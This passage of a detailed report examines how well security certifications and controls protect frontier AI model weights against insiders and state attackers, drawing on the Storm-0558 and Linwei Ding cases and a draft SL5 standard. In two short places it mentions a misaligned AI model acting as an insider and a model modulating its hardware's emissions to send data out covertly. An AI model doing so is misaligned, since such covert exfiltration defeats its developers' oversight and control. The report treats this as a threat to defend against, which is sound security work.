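| Regime | Who sets the scope | Who examines | What they test | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | The company | An accounting firm | Whether the controls had a suitable design on one date | A report, usually for customers only |
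| SOC 2 Type 2 | The company | An accounting firm | The design, and whether the controls operated over a period of months | A report, usually for customers only |
| ISO 27001 | The company | A certification body | Whether the company runs a system for managing security risks, with yearly follow-up audits | A certificate that states the scope |
| ISO 42001 | The company | A certification body | Whether the company runs a system for managing AI risks, with yearly follow-up audits | A certificate that states the scope |
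| FedRAMP High | The cloud provider, under government rules | An independent assessor, then a federal official | Controls for the most sensitive unclassified government data, with continued monitoring | An entry in a public list of services |
| Impact Level 6 | The cloud provider, under Defense Department rules | An assessor, then the department | Controls for data classified up to Secret | Little beyond the fact of authorisation |

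For a SOC 2 report, the company describes its system and writes its own list of controls. Accountants then judge whether those controls meet published criteria. The criteria always cover security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing.

In a Type 2 audit, the accountants usually check a sample. Suppose a manager must approve every change to who may use the weights' master key, and the company made 200 such changes during the period. If one of the 200 was improper and the accountants check 25 at random, they have a 12.5 percent chance of finding it. A Type 2 report is therefore good evidence that a process normally works, but it can miss a single improper change, which may be all a thief needs.

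ISO 27001 is a standard for managing security risks. The company assesses its own risks, decides how to treat each one, and records its choice of controls in a "statement of applicability". Managers may accept a risk they consider too expensive to remove. A company could record theft by a foreign state as an accepted risk and still conform to the standard, and someone who saw only the certificate would not know.

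ISO 42001 applies a similar method to AI governance. Anthropic describes it as the first international standard to set requirements in that field. It mainly covers how a company manages the effects of its AI systems, such as harm to the people who use them, so certification offers little evidence of how well the company protects its model weights.

FedRAMP dates from 2011, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Its three traditional levels (Low, Moderate and High) depend on how much harm the government would suffer if its data were compromised. "High" therefore reflects the sensitivity of an agency's data, not the value of the model that processes it. Many of the same controls do, however, protect weights stored inside the same boundary.

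Impact Level 6 adds the Defense Department's requirements for Secret data. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online list of controls for AI developers that takes this level as its starting point, it combines four sets of rules:

- FedRAMP High
- CNSSI 1253, the instruction for US national security systems
- an overlay for classified information
- FedRAMP+, the department's additions for cloud services

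Where two sets conflict, the later one in the list applies. This standard is much more demanding than a SOC 2 audit. But a developer that puts one copy of its model in an authorised Secret cloud normally keeps other copies elsewhere, which the authorisation doesn't cover.

### One set of controls at two companies

FedRAMP High and Impact Level 6 both draw on SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls that NIST published as *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) and updated in August 2025. NIST also publishes baselines, which are starting sets of controls from the catalogue for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

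Many of the controls contain blanks, called organisation-defined parameters. Three entries in the catalogue are especially relevant to weights.

**Boundary protection (SC-7)** concerns traffic in and out of a system. Open Security Architecture lists its many optional additions, called enhancements. One requires an organisation to install protection on individual machines but lets it choose the machines and the protection. Another, SC-7(9), blocks outgoing traffic that threatens other people's systems, so it is not aimed at theft.

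**Exfiltration prevention (SC-7(10))** is the enhancement that addresses theft. It requires an organisation to prevent information from leaving improperly and to test this at a frequency it chooses. The guidance in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration* suggests disconnecting outside links that aren't needed and looking for unusual traffic volumes. Cloudaware's *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration (H)*, a vendor listing, places the enhancement in FedRAMP High but leaves the test frequency blank.

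**Dual authorisation (AC-3(2))** requires two authorised people to approve commands or actions that the organisation chooses. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* explains that this reduces the risk from insiders, and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. NIST leaves this enhancement out of all three baselines, so companies generally have it only if they or a customer added it.

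Now take two imaginary companies that have adopted all three.

| Setting | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the strictest boundary lies | Around each group of servers that holds decrypted weights | Between the company's network and the internet |
| Exfiltration test | Every month, testers try to copy out a two-terabyte dummy weight file | Once a year, testers try to email out a document marked "confidential" |
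| Extra outgoing traffic that raises an alarm | 10 gigabytes a day | 5 terabytes a day |
| Actions that need two people | Decrypting weights, changing the key's policy, approving a new loading program | Deleting audit logs |

Both companies could truthfully report that they have the same three controls. A thief who stayed below the alarm threshold would need at least 200 days to copy a two-terabyte file at Company A, but only a day at Company B, where a single administrator could also decrypt the file before it was copied. Stealing only the data key would not trigger either company's alarm.

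An assessor may object to a setting that is obviously too weak, and FedRAMP sets some of the values itself. Customers can also set their own. For example, the U.S. Department of Education's *System and Communications Protection Standards* (2025) combine the SP 800-53 controls with department-specific values. But there is usually no outside customer to insist on strict values for an AI company's own weights.

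### What do the AI companies' certificates cover?

| Company | Certificates and reports it lists | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2; ISO 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701; FedRAMP Low and Moderate | Named ChatGPT products, the API, Codex and other services, with separate versions for government |
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2; ISO 27001; ISO 42001 | Commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API |

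OpenAI gives the most detail in *Product compliance status* (2026), which lists eight business products and marks which audits cover each one. All eight have at least two of SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and the privacy standard ISO 27701. The two government products have FedRAMP authorisation at Low and Moderate. The table does not include ISO 42001 or FedRAMP High, which RAND's SL4 benchmark requires.

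According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's latest SOC 2 report covers the twelve months to 30 June 2026, and an earlier report covers the first half of 2025, so there is no gap between the two audit periods. Users with a portal account can read the latest report. The portal also lists a public ISO 27001 certificate that covers the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu.

Some scopes are much narrower. OpenAI's compliance with PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's standard, covers only the parts of ChatGPT that support payments on behalf of merchants.

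Anthropic lists its certificates in an article about its commercial products and directs readers to its trust portal for copies. The ISO certificate there may define the scope more precisely than the article does.

These audits probably cover some copies of the weights. OpenAI can't run its API without the weights, so an audit of the API should include at least some of the servers that hold them. OpenAI's SOC 2 report also includes the confidentiality category, which can cover a company's own trade secrets as well as its customers' data. But the auditors may have concentrated on customers' data, since the report is written for customers. A reader would have to check the report's system description and list of tests for any mention of weight storage.

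The case that these audits cover training clusters is weaker. Of the five environments RAND considered, three (training, research and internal use) come before or outside the commercial products on these lists. The clusters may share some audited controls with the products, such as the company's login system or its checks on new staff. But sharing those controls doesn't show that anyone examined the clusters' storage, their outgoing connections or the list of researchers who can copy a finished model.

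Google and Microsoft have more certificates because they sell general cloud services, many of which have SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and FedRAMP High authorisations. Scope matters here too. A certificate for a Google storage service is useful to an AI company that keeps weights there, but it isn't evidence about the internal systems on which Google trains Gemini. The AI company also remains responsible for its own settings, such as who may read the stored file.

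### A stolen key at an authorised provider

In 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US government email. The affected email service was part of Microsoft's Office 365, which had FedRAMP authorisation at the time. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of US officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents, gives an unusually detailed account of how this happened in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

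When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system issues a token, a short signed message that other services accept as proof of who the person is. Anyone with the signing key can forge tokens. Storm-0558, which the board linked to China, had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts.

Several mistakes made this key far more powerful than it should have been:

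- Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed doing so.
- It replaced its consumer keys by hand, and stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage.
- No automatic alert told staff that an old key was still active.
- A flaw in how the email service checked tokens let a consumer key open business and government accounts.

The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

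The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion in June 2023, through an alert that the department's own staff had written. The alert used a detailed log of mailbox access, which the department had only because it paid for a premium licence.

By the end of the board's review, Microsoft also didn't know how or when the group had stolen the key, because it lacked the logs to find out. Hurst's account of a leak into an engineering environment matches Microsoft's leading hypothesis, but Microsoft found no evidence that the key had been there. The board recommended that cloud providers keep logs of access to such keys for as long as a key is active and at least two years afterwards.

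FedRAMP authorisation therefore did not prevent a key from remaining active for seven years, or ensure that anyone would notice its theft. The board found that government compliance requirements did not consistently include sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. Microsoft could have met the requirements while making some of these mistakes.

The board's comparison with other large providers shows how much security can vary among companies under the same regime. Google had redesigned its system to record the tokens it issued wherever possible, which helps it recognise forged ones. AWS used signing keys limited to particular users and actions. Neither company waited for FedRAMP to require these changes.

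One intrusion can't establish how many attacks the programme has prevented, and the board wanted to strengthen FedRAMP rather than abolish it. It recommended:

- regular re-examination of old authorisations
- special reviews of a service after a serious incident
- better logs for customers at no extra charge
- changes to SP 800-53 to reflect attacks on cloud identity systems

A similar theft could expose model weights if a cloud's storage and key management services accepted a forged token. The thief could then pose as an authorised employee and obtain both the encrypted weights and the data key that decrypts them. Microsoft invalidated the stolen signing key on 24 June 2023, but invalidating a key would not recover weights that had already been copied.

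### What Microsoft changed

In September 2024, Microsoft announced that it had moved its main signing keys into HSMs and a protected part of Windows and now replaced them automatically. By April 2025, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), it had also moved the signing service for consumer accounts to confidential VMs. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new* reports that by November 2025, about 95 percent of the VMs that sign tokens for business accounts were also confidential.

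These changes address the known mistakes fairly directly. Replacing keys automatically limits how long a stolen key works, and an HSM makes the key harder to copy. An intruder who took over the signing service might still be able to use the HSM to sign a forged token. Confidential VMs make such a takeover harder for someone who controls the host, though they are subject to the attacks on Intel and AMD processors described earlier.

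The evidence for the changes comes from Microsoft itself. More than two years after the board's report, Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of 18 security objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress.

### NIST's overlays for AI systems

SP 800-53 was not written with model weights in mind, so NIST is developing control overlays, which adapt the catalogue to AI systems. NIST called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until October 2026, when it changed the name to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST renamed the project to comply. The new name doesn't mean that the overlays are for AI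 more capable than today's.

NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), lists five uses that the overlays should cover: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. It also includes model weights among the components to protect.

NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay, NIST (2026), in January 2026. The outline targeted the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June, for the first two public drafts. The project page, last updated on 20 October, lists neither draft. NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources.

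The outline assumes that an organisation has already adopted the baseline for moderate-impact systems, which the US government defines as those where a security failure would have a serious effect, but not a severe or catastrophic one. That baseline may suit the outline's two examples, software that predicts when machines need maintenance and software that screens job applicants, but it is a low starting point for a frontier model that a state wants to steal. NIST asked for comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it.

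This overlay adds SC-7(10), exfiltration prevention, which the outline marks as absent from the moderate baseline. It applies the control to deployment and maintenance but not to training, on the grounds that theft may have less impact during training and ordinary IT methods may prevent it. But a frontier developer's finished model is as valuable on the training cluster as in the product.

The accompanying guidance mostly covers attackers who query a model to learn about it or its training data, rather than attackers who copy the file. Dual authorisation is not in the worked examples or on the longer list of candidates, though NIST describes that list as incomplete.

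The overlay for AI developers should be more relevant to weights. It is the fourth of five planned publications, after the one on generative AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes a plan to link the SP 800-53 controls to NIST's existing guidance on secure AI development and on the misuse of powerful models, if resources allow.

Following an overlay will also be voluntary for most companies. NIST invites organisations to adopt as many or as few of its suggestions as they find useful. A company that advertises its use of the developer overlay will therefore need to disclose which controls it adopted, what values it put in the blanks and which systems it applied them to.

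## Do certified controls stop an insider?

Certified controls can stop an insider from doing what a company's rules forbid. They do little against someone whose job requires access to the weights or includes writing the rules. A company can remove much of this risk by letting nobody access the weights alone, but it then depends on its staff to check one another honestly, and product certification does not test whether they do.

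Some apparent insiders are outsiders using an honest employee's account. RAND describes a case at LastPass, a password manager company, in which attackers exploited outdated software on an employee's home computer, recorded the employee's password, and used it to reach sensitive company material. A control that checks only passwords and permissions can't distinguish such an attacker from the employee.

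### Four people with legitimate access

| Insider | Controls that still apply | What the person is authorised to do |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who works with the weights | The HSM keeps its master key; limits on outgoing traffic slow a bulk copy | Run programs on decrypted weights |
| Administrator of keys or clusters | The HSM keeps its master key; confidential computing, if switched on, hides a VM's memory from the host | Change the key policy, the list of approved programs or the network settings |
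| Data-centre technician | A FIPS Level 3 HSM erases its keys if someone opens it; encrypted drives are unreadable without a key | Open servers, replace parts and attach equipment |
| Supplier's employee | Signature checks reject firmware that the supplier hasn't signed; Common Criteria evaluators inspect some suppliers' premises | Write or sign the firmware, or service the equipment |

A certified HSM does little to restrain the researcher, because the server has already used the data key by the time an experiment starts. Restricting how researchers work with the weights is more useful. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues bans interactive programming in the "Weight Enclave", the isolated group of systems with direct access to the model. Researchers would have to submit each program for testing and signing before it could run there. They could still try out ideas quickly on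 systems without direct access to the weights. This would slow some research, and few companies would accept the delay unless they took the threat very seriously.

The administrator usually has the most power of the four, because changing one rule can undo several other controls. The technician has less power over software but has physical access to the machines. Researchers have read a running virtual machine's memory with equipment that takes minutes to install, and chip makers leave defense against such attacks to whoever secures the building.

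Suppliers' staff are easy to overlook because they don't work for the developer. RAND cites the American retailer Target, whose attackers broke into a heating and ventilation contractor and used its access to Target's network. A chip supplier's staff could attack more directly, through firmware. Thiergart and colleagues want AI accelerators to reject any firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, even if the person installing it fully controls the host. That would stop the developer's own administrator from installing malicious firmware, but it wouldn't stop an employee of the manufacturer who could get the firmware signed.

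The draft therefore extends screening to outside developers and security requirements to subcontractors. It also classifies a misaligned AI model, one whose goals differ from its developer's, as a distinct kind of insider, but doesn't yet include controls specific to it.

### Following the policy, or changing it

A laboratory can test whether a product enforces an access policy, but the customer writes that policy later. The policy may give an insider access to the weights, in which case the insider doesn't need to defeat the product.

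Suppose a key policy lets 40 servers obtain the data key for a model. An administrator adds a 41st server to the policy in the evening, decrypts the weights there, copies them to a portable drive and removes the server the next morning. Every product still works as its certificate describes. The HSM unwraps the data key for a server that the policy allows, and the log records two changes by an authorised person.

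The main reason to doubt that product certificates protect against insiders is that a researcher acts within the policy that the product enforces, and an administrator helps to write it. Many evaluations explicitly exclude this problem. The Common Criteria profile for network devices, for example, assumes that administrators are trustworthy.

Certified controls can still help against insiders. A FIPS Level 3 device identifies each operator individually, so investigators may at least be able to identify the culprit from its log. A vendor can also include a two-person rule in its Common Criteria security target, and the laboratory would test whether one person could defeat it. But the customer still has to switch the rule on and choose the two people. Company-wide audits also examine how staff approve changes, but usually check only a sample of those changes.

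### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software that helps GPUs run AI workloads efficiently. According to the Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), this job gave him authorised access to confidential information about Google's AI hardware and the software that manages it.

Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account. He first copied the contents of internal documents into new files on his work laptop, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up offered him the post of chief technology officer, and he later founded his own AI company in China, but he didn't tell Google about either.

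He took designs rather than model weights. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes more than 2,000 pages about Google's custom AI chips, its GPU systems, a specialised network card, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

Google already had many of the controls that an auditor would look for:

- guards, cameras and badge readers at its buildings
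- two-factor logins and a check on every device that joined the network
- access to the most sensitive documents only for staff who needed them
- software that monitored and logged certain data transfers
- automated and human analysis of logins, with an alert if someone's badge and network address placed them in different locations

This list comes from prosecutors, who had a reason to present the controls favourably because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Even so, an auditor could have found all of these controls operating while Ding was copying files. He had permission to read the documents, and the monitoring didn't detect what he was doing with them.

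Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier uploads. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself as the head of his own company at an investor conference in Beijing. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun about 19 months before. Ding already had a one-way ticket to Beijing and was due to leave in nine days.

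Security staff also reviewed camera footage of the building's entrance. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* reports that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge on three days in December, while Ding was in China, to make it look as though he was at work. The colleague said Ding had asked for this.

At trial, Ding's lawyer argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets, and that Google and the prosecutors were turning workplace rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

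In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. Ding received one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

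Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet Google, which has a large security team, did not notice the theft for a year and a half. A careful thief working for a state would presumably be harder to catch.

The case is weaker evidence about weights because they are much larger than documents. As plain text, 2,000 pages take up roughly six megabytes. A two-terabyte model is over 300,000 times larger, so an alarm for unusual transfers would be much more likely to catch someone stealing it over the network. Research by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues has a similar limitation. The people they consulted thought every class of attacker, from OC1 to OC5, could readily exploit weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, but they were discussing training methods, which employees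 can remember and repeat in conversation. However, an insider who already has the encrypted weights needs to take only the data key, which is far smaller.

### Can a company remove single-person access?

A company whose policy gives every insider too much power can replace it with one that gives no single person enough power to take the weights. Attested key release, dual authorisation and HSM quorums can each enforce part of such a policy.

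With **attested key release**, no person needs to receive the data key, and an administrator who requests it from a laptop gets nothing. The weak point is the approved program, because a researcher who writes it could hide code in it that copies the weights. Someone else therefore has to review the code and confirm that the finished program matches it. Reviewers can miss a deliberate flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, so the program should be short. The control also depends on accurate attestation, which a technician may be able to falsify.

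With **dual authorisation**, the administrator in the earlier example would have had to persuade a colleague to approve the 41st server before adding it. RAND's SL3 measures include approval by several people, and Thiergart and colleagues want companies to enforce it through software or cryptography instead of relying on a written rule.

The second person must be independent of the first and understand the request. A junior engineer may not feel free to refuse a manager, and someone who approves 50 requests a day may stop reading them. An employee can also weaken a control as a favour, as Ding's colleague did, perhaps without knowing about any theft. The two approvers' devices must be independent too, because an administrator who can control both laptops may be able to give both approvals.

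Emergencies create another gap. NIST advises organisations to consider the risks of dual authorisation where public safety requires an immediate response. For similar reasons, companies often keep an emergency account that one engineer can use alone during an outage at night. A thief could use that account too, unless using it requires a second person or immediately alerts someone who can cut off access.

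**An HSM quorum** applies the same idea to the master key. The device performs a sensitive operation, such as restoring the master key from a backup, only after a minimum number of custodians, for example three out of ten, have identified themselves.

Companies can also divide the key so that no custodian knows it. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the point where a line on a graph crosses the vertical axis. Each custodian receives a different point on the line. Any two custodians can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but one custodian alone learns nothing about the key, because a line can be drawn from a single point to any possible key. To require three custodians, the company uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

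A quorum can greatly reduce the risk if the custodians are independent. Suppose each of ten custodians has a 1 percent chance of being willing to steal the key.

| Custodians needed | Chance that the group contains enough willing thieves |
|---|---|
| One | 9.6% |
| Two | 0.43% |
| Three | 0.01% |

The 1 percent is an assumption. The thieves would also have to find each other, which lowers the real risk, but the calculation assumes that each custodian decides independently. If a foreign intelligence service recruits one custodian, that person can help it approach the others, and the figures for two and three custodians then greatly understate the risk.

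Quorums also tend to cover only rare operations. A server that restarts overnight has to get its data key without waiting for several people to approve the request, so companies usually automate those requests. An insider who can misuse the automatic route doesn't need the quorum, so the company has to protect that route with attested key release and require two people to change its rules.

All three measures ultimately depend on people. Several people must act together to use one of the internet's most important keys, which computers rely on to check that website addresses are genuine. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) warns that two-person integrity and dual control rely on successful personnel security, and that neglecting it would put multi-person control at risk. A company that divides its keys among several custodians therefore still needs a way to decide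 whom to trust.

### Government clearance

Governments have long had a system for deciding whether to give a person access. In the US, an official reviews evidence about the person and decides whether to accept the risk, somewhat as an official does when accrediting a room.

A US government guide, the *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, explains that agencies base the depth of vetting on how much damage someone in the position could do. Applicants for a security clearance fill in a long questionnaire, the SF-86, about matters such as their finances, foreign contacts and criminal record. Investigators check the answers, and an official decides whether to grant the clearance.

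Vetting then continues for as long as the person has access. *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), guidance from the Defense Department's vetting agency, DCSA, ends periodic reinvestigations for contractors with clearances. These contractors must submit an updated questionnaire every five years, and DCSA relies on continuous checks in between.

An AI company can't easily copy this regime. Government investigators can consult police and intelligence records that are closed to private employers, and lying on the SF-86 is a federal crime. A company also can't simply ask for clearances for its staff, because the government grants them to people who need classified information, and a company's weights are not normally classified.

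Clearance isn't a guarantee either. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, held a high-level clearance throughout the nine years he sold secrets to Moscow. Clearance makes insiders harder and riskier to recruit, but a developer still needs controls that work when vetting fails.

### A private version with five levels

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues try to approximate government clearance for AI companies. They assign every position a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. These levels grade people's access and are separate from RAND's SL1 to SL5.

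| Sensitivity level | Background check | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A private version of the SF-86 | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form | Reporting foreign contacts and accepting limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Giving notice of travel and following dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | The form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving the company |

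Each level adds to the obligations of the levels below it. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Monitoring grows from occasional criminal-record checks and account audits to close observation of how custodians use the most restricted systems.

Only people at SenL-5 may enter the secure areas unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers' technicians and SenL-4 staff, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the company logs what they do. At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in every dual authorisation that involves the weights.

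These rules address the technician most directly. Attaching equipment to a server is much harder with a trained escort watching, although the escort has to know what normal maintenance looks like. The rules might have helped less in Ding's case. A SenL-3 employee has to report foreign contacts and follow limits on outside work, but Google's employment agreement already restricted outside work related to its business, and Ding hid his. A reporting rule gives the company grounds to act against an employee who lies, but only if it discovers the lie.

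The draft therefore also calls for an insider threat programme, in which security, legal and personnel staff share warning signs and can suspend someone's access. According to the NIST control it builds on, some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work, such as ongoing resentment or conflicts with colleagues. Most people who argue with colleagues never steal anything, so a company that treated every quarrel as a warning sign would harm innocent staff and might give others a reason to resent it.

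Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against the attackers they have in mind. They call it "inherently limited" and list its sufficiency as one of the draft's main open questions. Companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later version of the screening control, describes two options. A formal partnership with the government would provide the strongest assurance but might require new legal authority. Companies can also adopt the five levels of private screening on their own, though they would benefit greatly from government information.

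The doubt about vetting also affects the technical controls. The draft justifies dual authorisation partly because private vetting is weak, while the policy for the internet's root key says multi-person control depends on good vetting. Both can be true, because a second approver reduces the harm from one bad hire but offers much less protection if an intelligence service can place or recruit several people.

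### What privacy law allows

Close monitoring of employees is also a legal problem. Thiergart and colleagues list its feasibility in California and Illinois as an open question and name three laws:

- The California Privacy Rights Act gives employees rights over the personal data that larger employers hold about them, including a right to see it and, with exceptions, to have it deleted.
- California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires an employer to tell applicants and get their permission before it buys a report on their character or reputation.
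- The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, and lets people sue over violations.

The California laws matter most because OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco. None of the three bans vetting or monitoring, but they make secret monitoring difficult and give employees ways to challenge it. Companies with offices abroad also face other countries' laws, and the draft does not yet specify how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard.

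Having to tell employees about monitoring can help security, because it may deter someone who is tempted to copy the weights. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes making staff aware that the company monitors their interactions with the weights. But telling them also gives a determined insider some idea of what to avoid.

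## Do any certified controls hold against a state that makes the weights a priority?

No commercial certificate is good evidence that a product would withstand a state's most determined attempt to steal a model. Governments run stricter regimes for their own secrets, but a private AI company can use only parts of them. In the most detailed public plan for resisting such a state, certified equipment is only a minimum. The last defence is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, and the plan lists no certificate for it.

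### A thousand experts and a billion dollars

That plan is the draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security staff from AI companies, government and data centres. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

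The attacker in the draft belongs to RAND's OC5 class, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind an AI company close to automating its own research. A state that stole such a company's model could use it to develop better ones.

Commercial evaluations are far smaller. Five evaluators working on a product for six months would put in 2.5 person-years of work. A thousand people working for three years would put in 3,000 person-years, or 1,200 times as much.

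The certificates also aren't based on attackers nearly as capable as such a state. A small team of experts could exceed the attack potential that the top Common Criteria grade covers. FIPS 140 doesn't specify an attacker, and chip makers exclude most physical attacks from their threat models for confidential computing.

### What governments use for their own secrets

The US government has several regimes for protecting classified information from foreign intelligence services. Five of them are relevant to weights.

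| Regime | What it protects | What a private AI company can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| NSA Type 1 | Encrypted links and stored data | The equipment only through government cooperation or as a government contractor |
| Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) | The same, using two layers of commercial products | Most of the products and the published designs, but not NSA's acceptance of the result |
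| ICD 705 | Rooms and buildings | The construction rules, but not government accreditation without an agency as sponsor |
| TEMPEST | Signals that leak from equipment | Shielding and filters, but not all of the test limits |
| Trusted Foundry | Chip manufacturing | Access only when working on a government contract |

Type 1 equipment is encryption equipment that the NSA has certified for protecting classified information. A Type 1 network encryptor sits where a secure building's network meets an outside line and encrypts everything that leaves. The NSA takes part in the design, approves the algorithms and controls who may hold the devices.

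Thiergart and colleagues call Type 1 a higher standard than FIPS 140-3 Level 3. Outsiders can't easily judge how much higher, because the NSA doesn't publish its tests. The best public evidence of its strength is that the US government relies on Type 1 equipment for its own most sensitive messages. An AI company with a defence contract may be able to use Type 1 devices for that contract, but that wouldn't automatically let it use them for its commercial models.

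CSfC, the NSA's programme for protecting classified data with commercial products, requires two layers of encryption. One product encrypts the data and a second, independent one encrypts it again, so a flaw in either one alone should not expose the data. Agencies must also register the finished system with the NSA. An AI company can copy the two layers, but it has to check the finished system itself.

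ICD 705 is the intelligence community's directive for secure rooms. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous, soundproofed barrier with no gaps around ducts or cables. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff lock the secrets in approved containers, or within 5 minutes if the secrets are left out. A model running day and night on server racks would presumably fall under the 5-minute rule.

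The rules are public, so any company can build such a room. But the government accredits rooms for its own classified work and has no ordinary process for accrediting one that holds only a company's trade secrets.

TEMPEST is protection against leaking signals. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves and disturbs its power supply, and a nearby listener may be able to reconstruct some of the data from these effects. The draft requires radio shielding around the secure area, filtered power and a ban on wireless devices. Racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which must reduce signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

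Thiergart and colleagues' second reason for shielding the racks is that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its computer's emissions to send messages out. They have not settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding. Companies can buy shielded rooms and racks on the open market, but the US government has published only a redacted version of its TEMPEST test standard.

Through the Trusted Foundry programme, the Defense Department accredits manufacturers of sensitive parts to guard against sabotage during chip manufacturing. Someone who alters a chip in the factory could add a hidden way around every other protection. Thiergart and colleagues expect the programme to help only with some components, and only if the government cooperates. TSMC of Taiwan makes most leading AI accelerators, and an AI company can't simply move that production to an accredited factory.

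The company therefore has to rely on its suppliers' own precautions and on inspection. The draft's methods include X-rays, materials analysis, electrical tests, and trying out the security features on a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Sampling can easily miss sabotage limited to a few chips. If a state had altered 5 chips in a delivery of 10,000 and the company examined 500 at random, it would have a 23 percent chance of picking any of them, and would then still have to recognise the alteration.

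Government security regimes fail too. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor with a high-level clearance, took a large collection of secret documents from an NSA site in Hawaii. Encrypted links and shielded walls can't stop someone who has permission to be inside, so the draft combines them with personnel vetting and two-person rules.

### Two encryptors in a row

The network in the SL5 draft has no connection to the internet. It can span several sites linked by encrypted lines. It contains the Weight Enclaves, each of which must fit within a single building.

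Certificates matter most on the lines between sites. Each line needs at least two network encryptors in series, made by different companies and each validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or above. This follows the NSA's "Rule of Two", the principle behind its Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) program. Someone who taps the line has to defeat both devices to read the traffic.

Level 3 is stricter than FedRAMP, which requires validated cryptography but not at that level. However, Level 3 provides little evidence about the software that handles network traffic, where an attacker with access to the connection would probably look for a mistake.

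The second encryptor is meant to protect against such mistakes, and how well it does so depends on the attacker. If an attacker had a 10 percent chance of knowing a usable flaw in each product, and the two chances were independent, it would have a 1 percent chance of being able to get through both. A state with a 70 percent chance against each would have a 49 percent chance.

The higher figure may be closer to the truth for an OC5 operation. RAND explains that some states have access to large numbers of zero-days, flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about. China, for example, requires people who find such flaws to report them to the state before they tell the vendor. A defence that works against an attacker with two zero-days may fail against one with fifty.

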